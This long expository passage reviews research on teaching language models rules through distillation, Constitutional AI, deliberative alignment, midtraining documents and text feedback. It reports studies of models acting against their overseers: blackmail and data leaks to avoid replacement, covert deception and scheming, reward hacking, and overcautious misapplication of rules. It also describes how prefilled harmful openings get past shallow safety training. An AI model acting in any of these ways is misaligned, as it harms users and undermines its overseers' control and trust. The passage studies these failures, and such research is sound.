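1. Collect requests x, without answers.
2. Give the original model π₀ each request together with the rule c, and record its answer y.
3. Delete the rule, and fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the request alone.

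Training minimises this loss, where π_θ is the model with its new weights θ:

L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(y | x), with y drawn from π₀(· | x, c)

The rule c helps produce the answers but doesn't appear in the probability that training adjusts. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the loss is a sum over tokens. If the model gives the word "brakes" in the honest advert a probability of 0.02, that word adds 3.9 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.7.

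For the example rule, the training data would pair requests for adverts with honest adverts. The data would not include the rule, so the model would have to infer it from the pairs. If every request concerned a car, the model might learn to mention failing brakes but not a house's leaking roof.

### Criticising, revising and ranking answers

Models don't always follow a rule well on the first attempt, even when the prompt includes it. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle from a written list, and rewrites the answer. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

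In a further phase, a model reads two answers to the same request and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the preferred answer y⁺ beats the other answer y⁻:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

If the honest advert scores 2 and the misleading one 0, the probability of choosing the honest one is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards.

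The car rule would therefore produce revised adverts for fine-tuning and pairs of adverts with a label marking the better one. The label doesn't record why that advert won. If the honest adverts also happen to be better written, the reward model may learn to reward good prose rather than honesty. Tayal and colleagues describe preferences between answers as the most compressed form of verbal feedback, because they reduce a whole judgement to a single number.

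OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, keep the parts of a rule separate for longer. Developers break the rule into short statements that a language model can check, such as "the advert mentions the brakes" and "the answer lectures the user". They give each statement a weight and add the weighted total to the ordinary reward. With weights of 2 and −1, an answer that mentions the brakes but lectures the user earns 1 extra, and the same answer without the lecture earns 2 extra. A developer who finds the model too preachy can change the weight on lecturing and retrain the model.

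Rewards can also come from broad descriptions of character. In 2026, OpenAI mixed a small fraction of this training into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run, using conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being. The Decoder reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, which covered deception, flattery, cheating on tasks and health questions. This suggests that the effect reached well beyond the training conversations, though the count doesn't show how large the gains were.

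### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, the principles help generate answers and labels, but the model never trains on their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method that also teaches the model the content of the rules. The method relies on the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training and puts the relevant rules in its prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer. A reward model with access to the rules filters out poor results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. Finally, the same reward model scores new answers against the rules during reinforcement learning.

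This is context distillation with the reasoning included. For the car, a training example might contain the original request, then "Under the policy, I shouldn't help a seller hide a known fault. He told me that the brakes are failing, so I can't leave that out", and then an honest advert. The prompt no longer contains the rule, but the model learns to state it in its reasoning. It can then recall the rule for a request that looks different, such as one about a leaking boat.

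In OpenAI's example, a user wrote in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought, identified the policy against helping people break the law, and refused. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted malicious prompts better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones. But GPT-4o didn't reason before answering, so this comparison can't separate the effect of learning the rules from the effect of reasoning in general.

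In a later experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, taught o3 and o4-mini a short set of rules against covert action and compared the models before and after the training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rules prohibited strategic deception, required the models to treat doubtful cases as violations, and ruled out excuses such as "the greater good".

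Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These are averages across 26 tests that separate researchers designed to differ from the training tasks, so the improvement extended to new cases. The improvement was smaller in conversations chosen to represent everyday use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there and doesn't fully understand the gap.

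Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the failures that remained. In some, the model never considered the rules. In others, it reasoned about them and took the covert action anyway. In very rare cases, it invented a principle or badly misrepresented one. After the training, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

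Smaller models can learn the reasoning without becoming reliably safe. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used stronger reasoning models as teachers to write training examples for students that didn't previously reason and had between half a billion and 14 billion weights. A more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student, and the largest student lost about half of its performance on general tests after learning from a very small teacher.

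When a student gave an unsafe answer, its chain of thought often still had the form of safety reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The model's internal activity was also closer to that of the original, untrained student when it gave unsafe answers. They therefore chose whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model's by this measure. Successful attacks fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but performance on mathematics and general knowledge also fell somewhat. The student had evidently kept its original habits alongside the new ones. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI's models, which were far larger and had written their own training examples.

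OpenAI also measures how often its models comply with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how they should behave. It reports compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of the rise is because the older models were trained before the current version of the document existed. Models that reason at length generally complied more often than faster models from the same period.

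### Documents that explain the rule

Examples of good conduct can be consistent with several rules. If nearly all the adverts in the training data are for cars in good condition, the honest advert also sells the car, so the examples don't show whether the intended rule is to be honest or to make the sale. One response is to teach the model the intended rule before training it on the examples. Language models gain most of their knowledge from ordinary text, in a first stage called pretraining, so developers write more text of that kind about how the model should behave.

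For the car rule, a language model might write a magazine article about an AI that persuaded a seller to disclose a fault, a textbook passage on why buyers have to rely on sellers, and a short story in which an AI faces the same choice. None of these would be a request followed by an answer.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for liking certain cheeses. The first copy's documents said it was because the cheeses were affordable, and the second's said it was because they were American. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy came to prefer affordable things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American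 positions on economic and cultural questions.

They then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company data. The documents explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement, and the later examples were simple conversations. Training on both documents and examples reduced Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Training instead on examples with written reasoning, modelled on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the combination and to 14% with the reasoning examples. The combination's advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and with the largest sets of reasoning examples Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

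Li and colleagues also compared three ways of writing the same five rules. One version only stated them, another added reasons, and a third split them into many detailed subrules. The additions had the same length. Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules, but they differed in how often a model twisted its own rules to justify doing harm:

| Model | Bare rules | Detailed subrules | Rules with reasons |
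|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A model given only the rule about sellers and buyers might argue that nobody has agreed to buy the car yet, so there is no buyer to deceive. That argument is harder to justify if the model is also given the reason for the rule, which is that someone may drive off with failing brakes.

Anthropic gives a similar rationale for the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, which explains its intentions at length in the hope of cultivating good values. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that made these useful:

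| Further training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI acts well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much data of that kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The AI avoided the harmful action in every example behind the second and third rows, so correct actions alone can't explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues got the reasoning by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so context distillation can pass on reasons as well as actions.

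The advice set was also about 28 times smaller than the largest set of scenarios. In its version of the car case, a mechanic whose boss has told her to keep quiet about failing brakes might ask what to do, and the model would help her think it through. The model's own conduct isn't at stake in such conversations, but training on them changed what it did when it had to act itself. The final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, produced nearly all of the gain. That rewrite may have improved both the reasons and the advice, so it isolates the effect of reasons less cleanly than the scenarios do.

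Kutasov and colleagues then reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suspect that a model takes ordinary prose as information about the world, but may take a conversation as a sign that the assistant makes such things up when asked.

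### Where documents fall short

Training on documents had far less effect in an experiment from March 2026. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing between good and bad conduct. The AIs chose well in one version of the documents and badly in another. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, the models trained on the two versions scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversations. On tests with agents, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents, and on some tests the model trained on bad examples behaved better.

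These findings conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs in general rather than explaining a set of rules for the model, and no training on good conduct followed them. Li and colleagues had found that documents or examples alone worked much less well than the two combined. The documents seem to work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples, so they would have little effect without those examples.

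The later examples also have to be clean. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models to assign ships to trade routes. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. In a test where the two conflicted, a large model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

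The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which profit took priority over the charter. The same model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens about it. The effect was weaker in the other direction. In a model trained on text about profit, 2% of examples in favour of the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. By analogy, a few adverts that hide a fault, left by accident among thousands of innocent ones, might undo the effect of training on many essays about honest selling.

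Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and the models learned those five perfectly even without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations inside the documents with descriptions, so some of the improvement came from those demonstrations. Models can therefore apply a written rule to cases that nobody has demonstrated, but not reliably. The researchers based their methods on public descriptions, and leading laboratories may have better ones.

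### Learning from comments on particular answers

People often correct a model by commenting on one answer. A reader of the misleading advert might write, "You left out the brakes, and the buyer needs to know about them". Tayal and colleagues classify such feedback by when it takes effect. It can define the task in advance, help the model revise its current answer, or change the weights during training. They also arrange the training methods by how much of the comment's wording each method keeps. Some train on the full comment, some use it only to select good answers, and others reduce it to scores for separate steps or to a preference between two answers.

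In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to use comments to improve a model's first answers to later requests, when no comment is available. Their model answers a request, a critic comments on the answer, and the model writes a revised answer after reading the request, its first answer and the comment. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mostly taught the model to revise well, because the comment was always available for the second attempt.

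In their self-distillation method, the revised answer becomes a lesson for the original request. Each update moves the weights in this direction:

A ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), where A = R(y₁) − average R(y₀)

R is the reward for an answer, and ∇ again gives the direction that most increases the log probability. As in context distillation, the probability is no longer conditioned on the comment, but the reward now determines how strongly the model learns from each answer.

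It matters which average the method subtracts. Suppose the model tries a puzzle eight times and gets it right twice, then gets it right every time after reading the comments. The average first reward is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for each revision and the model learns from all of them. If the method instead subtracted the average reward of the revisions, which is 1, A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

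Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critic's comment from a request and an answer. It minimises −log π(c₀ | x₀, y₀) alongside the usual training on reward. When only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, reward gives the model almost nothing to learn from, but every failed attempt still produces a comment about what went wrong.

The model they trained was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model acted as the critic. The tasks were logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. These are the results for a single answer, with no comment available:

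| Task | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench stories (score out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

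The gains were largest where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. In mathematics, where the two differed more, the comments added only two to four percentage points. The Binary Matrix result is also less impressive than it looks, because ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts already reached 95.0%.

The wording of the comments mattered, since self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each one with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. But the critic had far more knowledge than the learner and may also have passed on some of its own ability. Comments from ordinary users would also be less consistent.

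Whether these methods teach a moral rule depends largely on the reward. Suppose the reward for an advert measures only how attractive it is to buyers, and is 0.8 for the misleading advert and 0.5 for the revision that mentions the brakes. If other first attempts also score 0.8, A is −0.3, so self-distillation makes the honest advert less likely. Feedback modelling would teach the model to predict the complaint about the brakes, but the reward would still teach it to leave them out of the advert. Shaping and compiled rules can also fail when the reward favours breaking the rule.

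### When a comment spreads too far

A model can also apply a comment too broadly. After the remark about the brakes, it might warn of brake trouble in an advert for a car with new brakes, or refuse to write a scene in a novel where a dealer cheats a customer. Stephan and colleagues studied this with 100 instructions that apply only in some situations, such as not using emojis in emails to one's boss.

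Each method received two scores. The in-scope score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much better the model follows the instruction than before in cases where the instruction applies. The out-of-scope score measures how much the same aspect of the model's behaviour changes in cases where it should stay the same, and is ideally 0. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the out-of-scope score.

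Their remedy, C3PO, builds three sets of training data from a single sentence of feedback. For the brakes, they might look like this:

- In-scope: a request to advertise a boat with a known leak. The model answers, then revises its answer to follow the feedback, and the data mark the revision as better.
- Near-scope: requests that look similar but shouldn't change, such as the advert for the car with new brakes and the scene in the novel. The data contain the model's original answers.
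- Out-of-scope: unrelated requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began, again with the original answers.

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope requests, and the unrelated ones come from an existing collection. Training then minimises:

L = L_preference(in-scope) + λ₁ L_copy(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_copy(near-scope)

The preference loss makes the revised answers more likely and the original ones less likely, relative to the original model. The copying losses have the same form as the loss for context distillation, but they train the model to repeat its old answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly this holds the rest of its behaviour in place. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average scores were:

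| Method | In-scope | Out-of-scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation plus original answers | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference training alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The model also applied feedback too widely when the feedback was in its prompt, so training isn't the only cause of over-application. Newer models may be better at judging when feedback is relevant. Adding the original answers to context distillation made it more selective but weakened its effect where the feedback did apply. This trade-off was smaller for C3PO.

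With this remedy, the data determine where the feedback applies, and GPT-4 has to guess this when it sorts the cases. Its guess may be wrong or open to dispute. For example, people might disagree about whether a seller has to mention a small scratch. If GPT-4 puts scratches in the near-scope set, it settles that question without any person having considered it.

C3PO stores what it learns from each sentence of feedback in a small set of extra weights, separate from the model's own. Stephan and colleagues added together the sets for two pieces of feedback, and across ten such pairs the model followed both about as well as it had followed each alone. Removing a set might also withdraw that piece of feedback, but the researchers did not test this.

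## Why advice may change words more than conduct

Uptake is shallow when an agent can state a rule, or obeys it in cases like the ones it trained on, but does not apply it to other cases. Suppose a language model has trained on the rule against helping a seller hide a known fault. It recites the rule correctly and immediately starts mentioning failing brakes in every car advert. But when a man selling his boat tells it that the boat leaks, it writes "no known faults" on the sales form. McCarthy wanted his advice taker to deduce the immediate consequences of whatever people told it, and this model has failed to deduce that the rule also covers the leak.

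### Correct reasoning and the wrong action

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma2, a family of fairly small open models from Google, a game with several buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own fixed average, and the player has 50 presses. A standard strategy gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

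Here t is the number of presses so far and n is the number on that button. An unpressed button has n = 0 and an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before returning to the best one.

The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion weights, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It gave the right button the highest score 87% of the time. When its scores were correct, it pressed the right button in only 21% of cases, and the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58%. In one reply, it gave the untried buttons an infinite score, wrote "We'll explore these later", and then named green as the highest, with a score of 1.47.

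In that reply the model pressed the button it had named. Its mistake came earlier, when it drew a conclusion that contradicted its own figures. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found the same pattern in newer models playing poker. Wang had them write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even by staying in, the rule for deciding, and their decision. Across three models, the action contradicted the written decision only 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. The figure had been 22% to 26% when a program inferred the decision from ordinary prose, because the models mention several options while they reason. Some reported gaps between words and actions may therefore be measurement errors.

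The models were less reliable at applying the rule. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. The rule was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points. Haiku restated the rule but only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify for Haiku, but only 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. Mistakes in comparing the numbers would have led to errors in both directions, so a habit of caution probably overrode the rule. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

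Schmied and colleagues tried to close the gap by using reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, with the game's rewards as the training signal. Both models then earned rewards closer to those of ideal play. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and it became less likely to copy whichever button had been pressed most often in the record. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button pressed increased the share of buttons tried further, from 50% to 70%.

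Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the largest model before any such training, and the improvements they report are in exploration and reward. A model could explore more because it had learned to act on its scores, or because it had learned to press new buttons regardless of its scores.

Reasoning before acting also seems to help models act on their beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-20b, fetch a key and walk through a locked door on a small map. To estimate where the model believed it was, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They defined the gap as the value of the best move,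 given those beliefs, minus the value of the move the model made. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

The first of those averages is rough because, without reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves in unfamiliar positions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

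### Professed values and actual choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison between the values models profess and the choices they make. Ten models answered a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. They then faced 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit posts, where each available action expressed a different value. The correlation between professed and chosen values averaged 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests, so models are not unusual in having this gap. The models did understand the values. When asked which action best fitted a named value, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average.

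The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask about those values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values with their choices in dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one of two values every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, because the ranking then left out weak preferences. A low correlation can therefore come from forcing a model to choose between values when it has no firm preference.

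Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of 16 values in its prompt. This did not reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and it made the Claude models less consistent. But such a ranking is harder to apply than one clear rule, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary advice.

*Lumen-bench* (2026) covers 16,822 cases from safety tests with specific rules in which a model made substantive use of a tool. In 8.6% of them, the model refused or objected in words while taking the harmful action. The rate was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls. But in 86% of the cases, the model complied without objecting, so both its words and its conduct failed.

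Asking an agent whether it is committed to a rule is a poor test of whether it will follow the rule. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge rated three agents' professed commitment to a policy at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, but the agents then broke the policy under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because every run received a high rating, the ratings could not distinguish the runs with violations from the rest. Asking what the policy required in the particular scenario might predict violations better, but the researchers did not test this.

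### How deeply models hold a taught claim

An agent may also fail to act on a claim because it never absorbed the claim properly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this with 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They compared three ways of teaching these to Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** They stated the fact in the system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
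- **Model editing.** They calculated a direct change to the weights that would replace one answer with another.
- **Documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts in which the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The indirect tests never mentioned the false fact. For the one about cake, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models taught by prompt or by documents usually applied the false fact in such tasks, unless the fact was absurd. Edited models mostly did not, and editing often implanted only one consequence of a fact.

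Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that relied on the fact, and they had another model argue against the fact for four rounds. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents mostly defended it. The first challenge is a little unfair to prompting, because a prompted model that drops the fact may only be obeying the newer instruction. The debate is better evidence because it relied on arguments.

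Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in the implanted facts. The researchers told a second model, Qwen3-32B, to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case it noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F. These results may be weaker evidence of conviction than they seem, because a model that reached a view early in its reasoning rarely reversed it, whether the view was true or false.

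Probes of the models' internal activations, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true, whether they came from a prompt or from documents. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of them and missed only the most plausible ones taught through documents. But a probe may be detecting some quirk of the invented documents, so the model may still believe a falsehood that the probe catches.

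The absurd facts show shallow uptake most clearly. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to check a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

All of these were isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about what one ought to do. A belief about oven temperature leads almost directly to an oven setting, whereas a model can believe that a rule exists and still break it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to testing beliefs about conduct. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models rewarded for this sometimes go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct,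 hoping it would then learn the exploits without the wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that the documents gave no protection against that misbehaviour.

### Rules that reach only the first few words

Uptake can be shallow even within a single answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured where in an answer safety training had changed two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and, at each token, compared the safety-trained model with the original by their KL divergence:

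Σ p ln(p / q)

The sum is over all possible next tokens, where p is the trained model's probability for each token and q is the original model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once the harmful answer had begun, the rest of it was almost as likely as before training.

This can satisfy the training because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.4. Cutting the first to 0.001 lowers the answer's probability to 0.0008, even if the second stays at 0.8.

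Whether a model refuses also depends largely on its opening words. The original Llama model, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure was 2.1%. Training could therefore make the model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin. The usual methods don't discourage this, because people who write example answers never start with harmful content and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to produce text that would be penalized.

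The remedy was to supply the missing examples. Qi and colleagues built 256 of them, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, the model trained to refuse straight away. The other half, it trained to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random between 1 and 100. To preserve its other abilities, they mixed in ordinary requests x′ with the model's original answers y′, and minimised the average of:

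0.2 × [−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log π(y′ | x′)]

After this training, the divergence from the original model was much higher at later tokens too. When an answer had already started badly, the model continued harmfully in 3% to 5% of cases, compared with 42% to 57% before. On ordinary requests, it won 49.5% of comparisons against a reference model, slightly fewer than the 51.8% it won before. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported that presenting the training material in stages had a similar deepening effect. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

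In the car advert, a model might likewise learn to open with "To be upfront with buyers" and then describe the paintwork without mentioning the brakes. It may still have registered the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more and more clearly as an answer goes on, although the signal is faint at the answer's own tokens.

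### Examples that fit several rules

One explanation for shallow uptake is that the training examples fit more than one rule, as the honest car adverts did. Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 supports this explanation. Nearly all of the model's training in harmless conduct at the time consisted of conversations without tools, which fit both "behave well" and "behave well in conversation". When it acted as an agent, it sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this behaviour substantially by adding descriptions of tools to the same training requests, even though the requests did not require them. In one test of sabotage, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, apparently because it had partly learned how Claude behaves rather than how any AI in that position should behave.

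Training on scenarios close to the test can hide the problem. When Kutasov and colleagues did this, harmful actions in the test fell, but misconduct on a separate set of automated checks did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

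### The smallest change that lowers the loss

Ambiguous examples explain why a model can learn the wrong rule, but not why it would learn the shallower one. A likely reason is that training changes the weights only as long as the loss can still fall. If a new opening phrase already makes the example answers probable, little loss remains to drive deeper changes.

The same reasoning applies to rules about conduct. A model can lower its loss on honest adverts by making the word "brakes" more likely after "car" and "fault", which is a smaller change than connecting adverts, forms and spoken answers through the idea of deceiving a buyer. But nobody has measured how large either change is for a rule like this one. The few-token result is the best evidence that training produces such shortcuts, and it comes from small models from 2023 and 2024 that did not reason before answering.

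### Facts stored in one direction

A third explanation concerns how networks store what they read. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

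The training loss explains much of this. A model that predicts the next token learns to make the film probable after the name, but no term in the loss rewards it for making the name probable after the film. Although Bayes' rule links these two probabilities, nothing requires the network to keep them consistent.

Changing the loss helps, as it should if the loss is responsible. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. GLM scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but Llama itself gained about 70 points when the researchers changed how they fine-tuned it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) later found that models answer reversed questions only if training has made them predict the name. Models trained in this way seem to store the two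 directions separately, rather than as a single fact that works both ways.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. "If the seller knows of a fault, the advert mentions it" does not imply that the seller knew of every fault in an advert. For advice, the direction in which a model has to recall the rule may matter more. A model trained on "The policy on used goods forbids hiding known faults" may recite this when someone asks about the policy, yet fail to recall the policy when it is given a leaking boat to advertise. That failure would look the same as shallow uptake, but the experiments with celebrities did not test for it.

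### Consequences that nobody draws

A training update makes the training text more probable, and any other change is a side effect. Training has no step like McCarthy's deduction routine, so a consequence of the advice affects the model's behaviour only if the text states it, if the side effects happen to include it, or if the model works it out while acting.

Several results show that the side effects can extend to distantly related topics. The gravity documents changed one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single description spread the belief less well than training on many kinds of document. But they generated the documents from long descriptions that included some of each fact's implications, so the models did not have to derive every implication themselves.

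Descriptions can also affect conduct. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of several fictitious chatbots, then on rounds of examples increasingly typical of one of them, Axolotl. This model adopted Axolotl's behaviour more readily than a model not trained on the descriptions, with a sharp rise from the fourth round. In the email agent test, Li and colleagues found that documents explaining the rules let Qwen2.5-32B reach a comparable result with about a fortieth of the example conversations.

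### Which explanations the evidence separates

In the poker and button experiments, the models wrote down the rule or the scores just before deciding, so their errors can't have come from failing to recall them. They also weren't guessing the rule from ambiguous examples. The remaining explanations are that they failed to draw the conclusion or that an older habit outweighed it. Haiku's errors were nearly all in one direction, and a firmer instruction halved them, which favours the habit explanation. Kutasov and colleagues likewise suspect that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave.

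The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues is the clearest evidence that ambiguity matters. Its two models trained on identical examples, so only the documents can explain why they learned different values. *Shallow Beliefs* shows that this influence has limits. Its documents did not change what a model learned from reward, perhaps because the reward had a stronger effect or because the documents did not make the intended lesson convincing.

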